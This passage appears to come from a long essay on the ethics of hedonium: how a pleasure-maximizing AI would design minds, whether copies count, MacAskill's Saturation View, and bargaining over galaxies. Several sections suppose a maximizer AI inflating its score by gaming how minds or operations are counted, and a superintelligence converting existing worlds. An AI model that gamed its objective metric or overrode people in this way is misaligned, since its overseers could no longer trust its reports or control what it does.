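| Fixed cost *k* | Welfare per mind | Cost per mind | Number of minds | Total welfare |
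|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 125 | 80 | 400 |
| 100 | 10 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | 20 | 500 | 20 | 400 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 101 | 99 | 990 |

The best level of welfare is 10 when the fixed resource requirement is 100, but only 1 when the requirement is 1. In the second case, many barely happy minds have about five times the total welfare of the 99 much happier ones.

Bostrom's shortcuts would tend to have this effect. Dropping memory or sharing machinery reduces the resources needed for each additional mind, so *k* falls, and the best plan moves toward more minds with less pleasure in each.

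By contrast, when new minds become harder to add, higher levels of pleasure become more efficient. Trammell notes that this happens over a finite period, because expanding through space brings diminishing returns. In the model, if reaching another site raised the fixed resources needed per mind from 100 to 400, the best level of welfare would double from 10 to 20.

The best plan is still uniform, as the budget argument implies. With a fixed cost of 100, it contains 50 minds, each with a welfare of 10, for a total of 500. Splitting the budget equally between minds at 5 and minds at 20 would give 40 of the first and 10 of the second, for a total of 400.

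The squared term is only an assumption. If a mind required *k* + *u* resources instead, happier minds would be more efficient, and the AI would make each one as happy as physics allowed. If the requirement were *u*² with no fixed part, less happy minds would be more efficient, and the total pleasure could grow without limit as the pleasure in each mind shrank toward zero. Presumably something would prevent that, such as a smallest pleasure that anyone can feel. But without a unit of pleasure, nobody can measure which of these formulas is closest to the truth.

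### Larger experiences

Two pleasures can be equally intense and still differ in amount. Trammell (2024), in *Experience size*, compares an ache in one arm with equally intense aches in both. The second experience is worse, and he thinks this is because the pain is bigger, in that it takes up more of the phenomenal field, the space in which a subject experiences everything at one moment. Opening a closed eye seems to enlarge the visual part of this field. On the simplest version of Trammell's view, the amount of feeling is the sum of its intensity across all the equal-sized parts of the field.

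This gives the AI a reason to keep some of the faculties that Bostrom's AI would drop. Without sight, sound or bodily sensation, there may be much less of an experience left to enjoy. Suppose that a mind with a field of size *s* yields *s* × *u* units of pleasure and uses *k* + *s* × *u*² units of resources, where *u* is now the intensity in each part. If *k* is 100, a mind of size 1 is most efficient at an intensity of 10, where it uses 200 units of resources and yields 10 units of pleasure. A mind of size 100 is most efficient at an intensity of 1, where it uses the same resources and yields 100 units of pleasure. The best pattern would then be a very large mind that feels mild pleasure.

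This assumes that a larger mind needs no more fixed overhead than a smaller one, which may be optimistic because combining more experience in a single mind could require many more connections.

Trammell disagrees about the size of experiences with Bob Fischer of Rethink Priorities, a research organization that has tried to compare the welfare of different species. Their disagreement is clearest for patients whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of the brain. Both accept that such a patient has two separate streams of experience. By Trammell's account, Fischer thinks each stream has nearly the original capacity for pleasure and pain, so putting the patient in an ice bath might be 1.98 times as bad as doing the same to someone with an intact brain. Trammell thinks each stream is about half as big as the original, and guesses that the ice bath would be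 0.99 times as bad.

The best design for hedonium would depend on whether Fischer or Trammell is right. If Fischer is, the AI could nearly double the pleasure in a blissful brain by cutting it in two, and might keep cutting as long as the pieces could still feel. Trammell suspects that moral weight grows faster than the number of neurons, which would favor large minds. He doubts that the first cuts would create value, since enough cuts would leave a worthless heap of neurons.

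I don't find that so strange, since a gardener can divide one plant into several healthy ones but not into dust. Trammell's comparison with the two aching arms seems stronger to me because it starts from a difference people can feel. He admits that our tendency to care more about larger animals might just be a bias toward minds like our own.

### Running a mind faster

Another way to get more pleasure from a machine might be to speed it up. Electronic circuits can send signals millions of times faster than neurons, so a digital mind could perhaps live through many lifetimes in a few hours. In 2021 Shulman and Bostrom gave this as one reason digital minds might come to have most of the well-being in the future. The argument relies on the intuition that how long an experience feels matters, rather than how long it lasts by the clock.

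In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen rejects the intuition that a simulated life contains the same amount of felt good and bad however fast it runs. He imagines that tiny probes record all the neural activity in the life of a woman named Simone. After her death, people use the recordings to simulate her life twice, once in less than an hour and once over several decades. If the simulations are conscious, both contain the same experiences in the same order, so many people conclude that they contain equal amounts of felt good and bad. Mogensen mostly discusses pain, but he expects his conclusions to apply to pleasure too.

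One argument for this is that Simone couldn't tell the difference from the inside. Mogensen answers with a simpler mind, which feels a constant pain and has almost no memory. It exists for one second in one case and two seconds in another. We can match each moment *t* of the shorter life with moment 2*t* of the longer one, and the mind couldn't tell the two moments in any pair apart, yet the longer pain seems clearly worse.

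A second argument is that both simulations carry out the same computation, and the abstract theory of computation does not include time. Mogensen replies that experience happens in time, so a model that leaves time out is incomplete.

He also doubts that felt duration could matter in itself. Time may seem to slow down in a car crash because our thoughts are racing relative to the events around us, but that alone wouldn't make a pain worse. Another theory is that consciousness comes in separate frames, like a film, and that more frames make an experience feel longer. That might matter if there were unconscious gaps between the frames and a faster mind had shorter gaps. But if each frame lasted 30 milliseconds and each gap 70, closing the gaps completely would multiply the conscious time by 3.3, not by a million. Even then, the gain would come from spending more clock time conscious.

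Mogensen presents this as a challenge to find a better theory of felt duration, and someone may find one. Still, his example of constant pain closely resembles hedonium, with pain in place of bliss. A mind in unchanging bliss might have no racing thoughts and no succession of events to speed up. If so, it is hard to see how its felt duration could differ from clock time.

If the amount of pleasure depends on clock time, the AI should consider slowing its minds down. A blissful simulation that took ten years instead of one hour would last nearly 88,000 times as long and, at the same intensity, contain that many times as much pleasure for the same number of computations. The simulation might stop being conscious if it ran too slowly, however. The gain per joule could also be much smaller, because hardware may use energy just to hold its state between steps. The machine that produces the most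 pleasure per computation could therefore be quite different from the one that produces the most per joule, although Shulman offered these as alternative measures of the same thing.

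## Whether identical copies of a mind add value

The case for repeating one pattern assumes that every copy adds as much value as the first. This is easy to accept for two people at the same concert, whose enjoyment differs in many small ways. It is harder to accept for two computers that run the same blissful program from the same starting state, because their experiences might not differ at all, which makes it less obvious that there are two experiences.

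### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, named the two possible answers to whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. Duplication is the view that they have separate though identical experiences, while unification is the view that there is only one experience and the second brain is a redundant basis for it. Neither view determines how many people there are, since someone could hold that one person has two identical experiences at once, or that two people share one.

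Whether duplication or unification is true affects what we should do. If someone copied a brain in severe pain, duplication implies that the copy would add a second severe pain, while unification implies that it would add none, so a hedonist would have no objection to making it. Bostrom finds it farfetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because a brain in exactly the same state already exists somewhere.

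Such a brain may well exist. He thought the cosmological data of the time made an infinite universe likely, and in an infinite universe random processes almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. If unification is true, every pain and pleasure a human could feel would then already exist, and nobody could add another. He thinks this is a reason to reject unification.

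In a 2008 mailing list discussion of the paper, a contributor named Bruno called the argument "wishful thinking". He has a point, since a view can be true even if it implies that our choices make no ethical difference. His own solution was that all experiences occur but some histories are rarer than others. That seems to require counting how often a computation occurs, which comes close to the view that copies matter.

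Bostrom's argument from evidence avoids this weakness. The radiation left over from the early universe has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some observers will get a faulty reading of 3.1, but far more will get 2.7, which is why a reading of 2.7 is good evidence. If unification is true, each exact experience occurs only once, however many observers have it. Experiences of reading 2.7 then no longer greatly outnumber experiences of reading 3.1, so a reading of 2.7 is only weak evidence of the temperature. A defender of unification would need some other account of how we learn from measurements.

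Unification also makes experience depend on remote events. For example, your brain could start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop two minutes later, when it enters a sequence of states that has already occurred in another galaxy.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only defender of unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same inputs, while someone swaps their matter piece by piece. He argued that if you start as one of them, you end up on the other side without ever crossing the table, so you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether the brains have traded places or traded matter.

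### Copies that differ in a small detail

A maximizer that accepts unification gains nothing from making exact copies of a mind. A thousand copies of pattern C, which uses 1 unit of resources and is worth 3, have a total value of 3 instead of 3,000. Running one copy for longer doesn't help if it only loops through the same second, because unification also merges identical experiences at different times.

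But the maximizer needs very few extra resources to avoid exact copies. It could put 20 dots at the edge of each mind's visual field and make each dot one of two shades of gray, which the mind can tell apart but doesn't care about. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways to color the dots. Each gives a slightly different experience with the same pleasure, so the full set is worth 3,145,728. Every further dot doubles the number of versions. With 300 dots there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ versions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

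The dots need not take many resources. If each one adds 0.0001 units to the resources a mind requires, 20 of them raise the requirement from 1 unit to 1.002. A million units are then enough for 998,003 minds, all different, and their total value is only 0.2% lower than exact copies would provide if every copy added full value.

The dots have to be part of the experience, because changing a serial number that the mind never perceives would leave the experience the same. Each mind would need a little perception, or some other feature that could vary. The difference also has to last, since two minds that diverge only in their final minute have identical experiences until then.

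A stricter version of unification might also merge identical parts of experiences. Two minds that felt exactly the same warmth against different backgrounds of dots would then have only one pleasure between them. The maximizer would have to vary the pleasure itself, perhaps by spreading the warmth slightly differently through each mind's imagined body. The minds would still all live the same kind of life, so unification rules out exact copies but doesn't, on its own, bring back any variety that people would miss.

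Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job" (2015, in Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Powers, complete mental revision, ultraintelligence, posthumanity…*) uses unification to explain why God allows evil. When Job asks why this universe isn't perfectly just and happy, God answers that he has already made one that is. On a computational theory of identity, two people who experience nothing but bliss are the same person, so a second perfect universe would add nobody, whereas a flawed one adds people whose lives are still worth having. Job then asks why God didn't make the same perfect universe with a cubic sun. God replies that he did, and that he made every other perfectly happy variation too before he started on universes with a little evil.

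God runs out of perfect universes to create only because his resources are unlimited. A maximizer with a finite stock of matter would use it all on trivial variations of the best experience and never reach the flawed ones. In a reply to comments on Forethought's draft about the Saturation View, MacAskill similarly says that God chooses between a mildly happy Job and nothing, while we would be choosing between a novel life and a happier one that repeats what already exists.

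MacAskill also compares what the story and the Saturation View imply about a second copy. If the first experience is worth 3, these are the verdicts, along with that of a total utilitarian who accepts duplication:

| View | Exact copy adds | Copy with one dot changed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Unification, adding up the values | 0 | 3 |
| Duplication, adding up the values | 3 | 3 |
| Saturation View | Slightly less than 3 | Slightly less than 3 |

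The Saturation View is about how much experiences are worth, so it can accept that two identical experiences exist and still give the second a little less value because it resembles the first. Changing a tiny detail of a copy adds almost no value, since near-duplicates lose value in the same way as exact ones. While drafting, MacAskill tried to base the view on unification, the idea that identical experiences count as one. He found that the best future would still be a huge number of almost identical lives, which he had hoped to avoid.

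### When one machine becomes two

Duplication implies that copies count, but a maximizer also has to know what makes something a second copy. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind and its virtual surroundings, and he splits every wire lengthwise in stages. He first imagines a plane along the middle of each wire, which changes nothing. Then he slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane, and finally he moves the two halves far apart. By the end there are two computers and, if duplication is correct, two experiences.

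He thinks the second experience begins when the two halves of each wire are insulated from each other. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. Insulation lets each half respond to its own inputs whatever happens in the other. On this view, there are two minds because the halves could behave differently, even if they never do.

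Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, describe a water-based computer with a switch that slices every gate and connection in half, or rejoins the halves, without changing the amount of matter. A maximizer that accepted Bostrom's account would leave the gates and connections sliced, since it would get two blissful minds from the matter of one. It would slice again to get four, and continue until the channels were too thin to work.

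*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) lists this case as a challenge to computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Some people find it hard to believe that a switch could double the number of experiences. They could hold instead that the quantity of experience depends on the amount of matter involved. Each half would then have half as much, and the maximizer would gain nothing by slicing.

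Duplication can also be partial. Suppose an engineer doubles each logic gate but joins the two outputs before the next gate. Bostrom thinks this creates no second experience, because a single gate is too simple to support one and the joins keep the two copies from acting independently. In his view, if a larger section of circuitry runs separately for long enough, it produces a fragment of a second experience, consisting of whatever that section would have produced on its own.

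Whether identical copies add value affects how a maximizer would guard against errors. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (2013) considers a computer that performs every computation twice for reliability, and notes that anyone who counts duplicate programs separately must apparently count two observers. By Bostrom's test, a machine that merges the results after every gate has one mind, while a machine that runs the whole program twice and compares only the final results has two. A maximizer would prefer the second design because it provides an extra mind as well as a check for errors.

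Bostrom suggests that a computer with unreliable parts might produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85 of one. He considers logic gates that give the right output 99% of the time, and a run on which all of them happen to get it right. Engineers could move by tiny steps from perfect gates to gates that output pure noise, and he thinks it implausible that experience would vanish at one exact point along the way. He proposes that its quantity falls smoothly. Pleasure in such a machine would feel just as intense, but there would be less of it, in the same sense that there is less when one person feels it instead of two. Someone could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the mind exists, but Bostrom thinks fractions would usefully refine that answer.

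If thinner parts are less reliable, slicing is useful only up to a point. Suppose one thick machine produces 1 mind, two half-size machines produce 0.85 each, and four quarter-size machines produce 0.4 each. The totals are 1, 1.7 and 1.6, so the maximizer should slice once. It couldn't discover these fractions by asking the minds, because a fractional mind would notice nothing unusual. Very noisy hardware would be a poor choice anyway. If gates are right 99% of the time, a 1,000-step program would run correctly about once in 23,000 attempts.

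### Recordings and shared hardware

Lookup tables make it harder to say whether a second run has taken place. *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020) describes a machine that simulates conscious beings by stamping rows of symbols into sand, calculating each row from the one before. According to the paper, the beings have the same experiences again if the machine calculates and stamps the whole series again. In a variation, the machine first sets each stamp by looking up the symbol from the earlier run. It then also does the calculation, but this changes nothing because the stamp is already correct.

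An engineer could now remove the calculation without changing how the sand looks. If the experiences then stop, it is because the machine has lost a step that made no difference to its output. If they continue, copying out a recording is enough to produce bliss. Many functionalists would say the experiences stop, and Bostrom's emphasis on what would happen under other inputs also favors that answer.

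Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors of a GPU cluster?*, points out that the clusters of chips behind chatbots often interweave the computations for many different responses. If one of those computations would be conscious in isolation, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them. The experiences might also merge or form an incoherent blend. In other work, Shiller describes circuits whose parts each have a fixed role in a single system, such as a chip built only to run one hashing algorithm. If consciousness required such dedicated parts, minds couldn't share hardware at all.

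Take again the mind that costs 100 units, 90 of them for parts it can share, and suppose that playing back a stored run costs 1 unit. A maximizer with 1,000 units could choose among these designs:

| Design | Experiences if sharing and playback count | Experiences if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10 separate machines | 10 | 10 |
| 91 minds on shared machinery | 91 | 1 |
| 1 computed run and 900 playbacks | 901 | 1 |

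An AI that maximizes expected value would prefer sharing to separate machines if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that the shared minds count separately. The threshold for playback is only 1%, so an AI that was 98% sure that recordings feel nothing could still fill its galaxies with them. If identical experiences count only once, as unification holds, the playbacks would add no value even if recordings do feel something, because they are exact repeats. Sharing might still be worthwhile if each mind's own 10 units were enough to make its experience different from the others'.

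Counting computations directly is no easier. Suppose part of a machine can be in any of *n* states, and we define a bit as 1 whenever the state is on some chosen list. The part's actual state is on 2ⁿ⁻¹ of the possible lists. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) points out that a naive count would therefore give 2ⁿ⁻¹ runs of a computation that the machine performs only once. An AI that counted this way could double its score by giving the part one more possible state, without adding any experience. The paper concludes that we need a rule for deciding which runs are independent.

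*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) discusses counting basic operations instead of digital individuals, which avoids deciding where one individual ends and another begins. That may be reasonable for a rough estimate of the amount of digital thinking, but it would be a bad target for a maximizer. An AI that scored itself on operations would have no reason to use lookup tables or shared machinery, because both reduce the count, and it would score just as well by running programs in which half of the steps undid the other half.

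## The case for filling the universe with hedonium

If each copy of a blissful mind has its own pleasure, a total utilitarian hardly needs a further argument for making as many copies as possible. For anyone who doubts total utilitarianism, the best argument available comes from MacAskill, who rejects its conclusion. It starts from two modest principles that almost all prominent theories of population ethics accept.

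In Forethought's paper on the Saturation View, MacAskill compares two worlds with equally large populations. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and hardly any two people are alike in body, personality, talents and achievements, but the best life is only modestly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is a perfect copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives the same life. Variety seems clearly better to MacAskill.

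Under the first principle, Pareto, one world is better than another with the same people if everyone is at least as well off in it and someone is better off. Under the second principle, Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are.

Suppose Variety contains only a potter with a welfare of 90, a sailor at 95 and a mathematician at 100. Now suppose the potter and the sailor rise to 100 while leading the same kinds of lives, so that the potter still makes pots but enjoys it more. This raised world is better than Variety by Pareto. It has three lives at 100, and so does Homogeneity, a world of three identical mathematicians, so the two are equally good by Anonymity. Homogeneity is therefore better than Variety.

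A homogeneous universe has higher total welfare than a varied one, but it also has higher average welfare and distributes welfare more equally. The argument therefore doesn't require adding up welfare, and egalitarians and people who care about average welfare have as much reason to accept its conclusion as total utilitarians do.

The argument still works if no potter's life could be as good as the mathematician's, provided the same three people could live either kind of life. Turning them all into contented mathematicians would then be a Pareto improvement, with no need for Anonymity. To reject this conclusion, a critic has to hold that the kinds of lives a world contains matter in addition to how well those lives go. MacAskill holds this because he thinks variety is valuable in itself. He applies Pareto and Anonymity only when comparing worlds with the same mix of kinds of lives. On his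 view, the raised world is still better than Variety, but it need not be equal to Homogeneity, which has no potters or sailors.

### From Homogeneity to hedonium

Homogeneity is still far from hedonium, since its inhabitants could all be novelists with large families. A supporter of hedonium must also accept hedonism and take a view on how many minds to create. Pareto and Anonymity only apply to populations of the same size, so they can't settle whether to make many mildly happy minds or fewer happier ones.

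Supporters can more easily argue that the best use of resources would look nothing like present human life. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. They describe nine ways digital minds could surpass humans, including needing fewer resources to live, having very easily satisfied preferences and feeling more intense pleasures. Although some of these matter only to hedonists and others only to people who value satisfied preferences, together they make it likely that super-beneficiaries are possible on most popular accounts of well-being.

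### A complaint from those who lose out

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to Variety from the point of view of the people in it. As Forethought reports the objection, moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular person's life worse and nobody's life better. In the example, the potter drops from 100 to 90 and the sailor from 100 to 95, while the mathematician stays at 100. You could tell the potter that the universe is now more varied, but nobody benefits from that. (If Variety contained different people from Homogeneity, nobody would have a complaint, and supporters would have to fall back on Anonymity.)

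*The Reified Referent*, a post on the EA Forum, develops the point with two people in sealed rooms who will never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage while the second eats a wonderful meal. In the other, both eat the meal. The massage and the meal are equally good, so neither person would have a reason to switch worlds. According to the post, calling the first world better makes sense only if we imagine an onlooker who can see into both rooms and likes the contrast.

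This argument might seem to count equally against total utilitarianism, since nobody experiences the sum of everyone's pleasure either. The post replies that somebody at least feels each of the pleasures being added, while nobody feels the resemblance between two pleasures in separate rooms. But if two people in the sealed rooms have welfare levels of 2 and 10, nobody feels the inequality either. Anyone who would still prefer 6 and 6 already cares about a pattern across lives, and the post leaves this case unresolved.

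MacAskill has two replies to Thornley. The first is that the claim about Variety was always about the pattern of value in the world, not about each person in it being better off. The second is that Strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or the natural environment beyond their effect on people's welfare. The second reply is a fair description of what accepting the objection implies, but a hedonist already denies that these things have any value beyond that effect.

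MacAskill's other reply compares a world to a single life. Suppose you choose a very long life with many different wonderful experiences over one that repeats your best moment forever. Your future self could complain one afternoon about getting less than the best, but the complaint would be misguided because your life as a whole is richer. Utilitarians tend to deny that the boundaries between people have deep moral importance, so he concludes that they should value variety across lives as they would within one.

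Thornley could reply that variety within a life benefits the person living it, while variety across separate lives benefits nobody, unless we are all somehow living one life, which MacAskill suggests only as a poetic way of putting the thought. A strict hedonist could also reject the first step of the analogy. If the repeated moment really never becomes dull, it contains more pleasure than the varied life, so the hedonist should choose it.

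However, supporters shouldn't claim that nothing can be better unless it is better for someone. That principle is much stronger than Pareto, which is only a sufficient condition for one world to be better than another. It would rule out Variety, but it would also remove the reason for making hedonium, since a blissful mind that nobody creates isn't worse off for not existing. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a view of this kind, which Jan Narveson summed up in the slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people." They point out that a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit the effects of climate change on future generations, and they expect most people to reject it for reasons like that.

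### Explaining away the recoil

Many people who follow the argument still find Homogeneity dismal, and hedonium more so. Supporters try to explain this reaction without accepting that anything of value is missing.

A reader commenting on Forethought's summary of the Saturation View argues that people object to a uniform world because they imagine being bored in it. But the stipulated welfare levels already account for any boredom, so marking the world down for its lack of variety counts the boredom twice. The reader thinks we can't help doing this, because nothing in human experience stays perfectly good forever.

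Variety is also useful because it helps people explore and learn, and it makes a society less likely to commit entirely to one mistake. If we are unsure what matters, a varied future is more likely to include some of it. We would probably have come to like variety for these reasons even if it had no value of its own. MacAskill considers both explanations and finds that Homogeneity still seems worse. He thinks many people would choose the varied life over the repeated moment even if boredom were ruled out.

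The reader answers that people who make that choice haven't ruled boredom out. That may be true, but if we can't trust our reactions to a life of unending bliss because it is too unlike anything we know, we can't trust the thought that it would be wonderful either.

Another reader tests the intuition on pain by comparing two futures. One alternates between the worst possible torture and a very slightly milder one, while the other contains only the milder one. The first is more varied, but the reader would choose the second because it hurts less, and suspects that we like variety among pleasures only because we have so often enjoyed it. MacAskill's own intuitions about torture are mixed. He feels weakly that varied tortures are worse than a single torture repeated, if the total suffering is the same. He could also treat all suffering as one kind, but he would then need to explain why variety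 matters only among good experiences.

Pearce attributes people's recoil from utilitronium to the fear of losing themselves. If someone converted your body into utilitronium, the bliss wouldn't seem to be yours, whereas a large permanent improvement in your mood would leave your memories and values mostly intact. Yet people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or that they lose their sense of identity during it. Pearce asks whether anyone would want such a state to stop if it were far more intense and available indefinitely.

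This explains why people don't want to become hedonium better than it explains why they dislike Homogeneity. Nobody is converted in that comparison, and the people in both worlds have memories and a sense of self. Pearce's example of an anonymous rock on the far side of the moon works better. He expects most people would be indifferent if someone turned it into utilitronium, which suggests that they object to the loss of what is destroyed rather than to the hedonium. But a supporter needs more than indifference. On a hedonistic total view, converting the rock might do more good than any charity in history, and hardly anyone reacts as though that were so.

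The size of the pattern seems to matter too. One reader of Forethought's replies finds copying an improved Earth over and over much less bad than copying one happy person. That is some comfort to people who value relationships for their own sake and so need a larger pattern, but not to a hedonist whose best pattern is a mind containing only warmth.

Debunking arguments can also be used against supporters. Pearce thinks the prospect of utilitronium can motivate only a rare kind of "hyper-systematiser" attracted by its simplicity and elegance. If so, their enthusiasm could be explained away as easily as everyone else's distaste. The argument from Pareto and Anonymity would remain, because it doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the result.

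### Who accepts the conclusion

MacAskill says that "a bunch of people" responded to his draft by saying that Homogeneity really is the best possible future. Thornley also thinks Homogeneity is better than Variety. Someone can hold either view without thinking that anyone should convert galaxies or destroy the existing world to bring Homogeneity about.

Many of the best-known statements about hedonium only describe what a theory implies. For example, Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective, we ought to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries once they exist and let humanity perish if we are no longer useful, but they recommend something quite different.

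Pearce did as much as anyone to popularize the idea of a utilitronium shockwave, though he doesn't want one to happen. In Pearce and Joy's *The Hedonistic Imperative* (2025), an interview by William Joy, he describes himself as a negative utilitarian, for whom preventing suffering is all that ethically matters. He says classical utilitarianism would oblige a future superintelligence to obliterate even a blissful civilization with a utilitronium shockwave, since its duties continue until every accessible atom is utilitronium. Negative utilitarianism would not, because its duties end once suffering does. He has argued that people worried about threats to intelligent life may therefore have more reason to fear classical utilitarianism than negative utilitarianism.

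Pearce would like to replace pain with "information-sensitive gradients of bliss." These minds would still feel better or worse depending on how things were going, but their low points could be richer than our best moments. He thinks intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, so a uniformly rewarded mind would lose its critical insight and be unable to look after the universe it lived in. Although he cares only about suffering, he aims for bliss because he wants to eliminate boredom, disappointment and even faint regret that life isn't better.

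Pearce accepts the label "lexical" negative utilitarian, meaning that happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. A universe of hedonium and a universe of gradients could both be free of suffering, but the hedonium would contain more happiness. This is awkward for Pearce because the tie-breaker then seems to favor the shockwave, provided nobody suffers while it arrives. He could reply that a tie-breaker makes one outcome better without creating a duty to bring it about. He also denies that digital computers can have unified experiences and thinks that pleasure and pain probably require carbon chemistry and liquid water, so on his account a universe of computer programs would contain no bliss.

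### Sparing the Milky Way

Bostrom considers what should happen if a superintelligence concluded that hedonistic utilitarianism was the correct morality. He suggests turning almost everything into hedonium but keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where people and animals could flourish for billions of years. About a hundred billion other galaxies would still become hedonium. He is inclined to prefer this outcome and says this preference is consistent with placing great weight on morality.

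The mathematician Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, disagrees. The other galaxies are the same in both plans, so the choice concerns only the Milky Way, where the preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve would be worse than everything else people have ever done wrong. Defending that choice by pointing to the hedonium elsewhere would be like excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people were still alive. Haggstrom admits to sharing Bostrom's preference but doubts that it shows much regard for morality.

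Haggstrom is right under an additive theory, because distant hedonium doesn't reduce the value of hedonium here. A supporter would have reason to spare a planet only if they doubted the theory or needed other people's cooperation. Real supporters presumably have some doubt, and they might need cooperation.

Suppose a supporter is 99% confident in the case for hedonium and gives the remaining 1% to a view on which sparing the Milky Way alone would achieve almost all the possible value. The Milky Way is one of 20 billion reachable galaxies, by Forethought's count. If the best feasible future counts as 1 on each view, sparing the Milky Way has an expected loss of about 0.00000000005 and an expected gain of nearly 0.01. The supporter should therefore spare it, even with only a one-in-a-billion doubt.

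This result depends on giving both views the same scale. Suppose we instead compare them in units of welfare, and a galaxy of hedonium contains a trillion times as much welfare as a galaxy of human civilization. Then even someone with only 1% confidence in the case for hedonium would convert everything. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that each answer follows from some way of handling moral uncertainty. They find it more plausible that we should set some resources aside for existing humans, even if we think using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

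They compare three policies, which a total utilitarian and an ordinary person would rate roughly like this:

| Policy | Total utilitarian | Ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|
| All resources to humans | Very poor | 100% |
| All resources to super-beneficiaries | 100% | Very poor |
| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% | 90% or more |

If each side had an even chance of getting everything, each could expect a little over half of what it wanted. Both would do much better with the split. The split is also far more generous than Bostrom's preserve, because 0.01% of 20 billion galaxies is two million.

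### When bargains work

Even a supporter who was certain that hedonium is best could gain from a deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a society in which most people want a pleasant, recognizably human utopia and a smaller group wants to maximize total welfare. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took every other galaxy, each group would get very nearly the best future it could hope for.

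For example, suppose there are 20 billion galaxies, and supporters of hedonium and a group that cares only about the Milky Way each begin with half of every galaxy. Without a deal, the supporters can fill the equivalent of 10 billion galaxies, and the other group has half of the Milky Way. If the supporters trade their half of the Milky Way for the other group's half of every other galaxy, they almost double their total and have only one galaxy fewer than they would with no rivals. The other group gets all of the Milky Way.

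Pearce proposes a similar division, which he calls theoretically inelegant but pragmatically effective. Utilitronium would fill the universe except for one region, inhabited by minds that experience varying degrees of bliss. These minds would presumably not mind what happened to inert matter beyond their world.

These deals work because the two sides want different things. They could also differ about which locations they value, how long they are willing to wait or how much risk they will accept. Sometimes both sides can use the same resources. People who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree to create beings who have plenty of both. If a galaxy of such beings gave each side 90% of what it wanted from that galaxy, filling every galaxy with them would give each side 90% of its ideal future, compared with 50% from dividing the galaxies equally.

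Bargaining achieves much less when both sides value every additional galaxy as much as the last. Suppose one hedonist thinks the best pattern is a vast mind with mild pleasures, and another thinks it is a tiny mind in ecstasy. Each loses every galaxy the other gains, and a compromise pattern might be nearly worthless to both. They could find it easier to bargain with an environmentalist than with each other. Forethought notes that even two committed classical utilitarians would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best.

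Such rivals might become common. Very rich people could run out of ordinary things to want and start wanting things they could never have enough of, such as blissful copies of themselves or shrines in their own honor. Forethought's rough guess is that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences when the bargaining takes place, altruists would make up only about 1% of everyone whose desires grow in proportion to resources. Only some of those altruists would want hedonium.

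Modest-sounding values can also be hard to satisfy. Someone might think that the total value of the universe has an upper limit. If the universe is huge and full of alien civilizations, humanity can change that total only slightly, and within that small range each extra galaxy adds about as much value as the one before. That person would bargain like a total utilitarian. One galaxy would satisfy only people with more local concerns, such as whether humans and their descendants flourish.

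Timing also matters, because people who are still short of ordinary goods may happily give up distant galaxies in return for them, but will ask for more once they are rich. A small ruling group might include nobody who wants hedonium, and a majority might ban it. Forethought thinks that superintelligent advisers could find deals that people would miss, and that new kinds of contracts could make those deals impossible to break.

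Shulman and Bostrom see keeping the agreement as the harder problem. Digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans and have strong moral claims to whatever humans had reserved. One solution would be to design a large majority of digital minds to want to honor the agreement, although it may be wrong to engineer someone's preferences to secure their consent. Hedonium itself would pose less of a problem, since a mind with no language or executive function can't make demands. The danger would come from the agents who build and maintain it, who might later want more than the agreed 19,999,999,999 galaxies.

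### Threats

The ability to bargain also makes extortion possible. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the world is worse by his standards than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he loses resources he could have used to do good.

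Supporters of hedonium would be unusually exposed to extortion. A hedonistic utilitarian cares about pain wherever it occurs, so an extortionist could threaten to make dolorium in any galaxy, whereas someone who cares only about life in the Milky Way has little to fear from events in other galaxies. Suppose someone carries out such a threat, and 2% of galaxies become dolorium while the other 98% become hedonium. If pain and pleasure are equally efficient to produce and count equally, the total value is still 96% of the maximum. If a galaxy of dolorium is 49 times as bad as a galaxy of hedonium is good, the total is zero.

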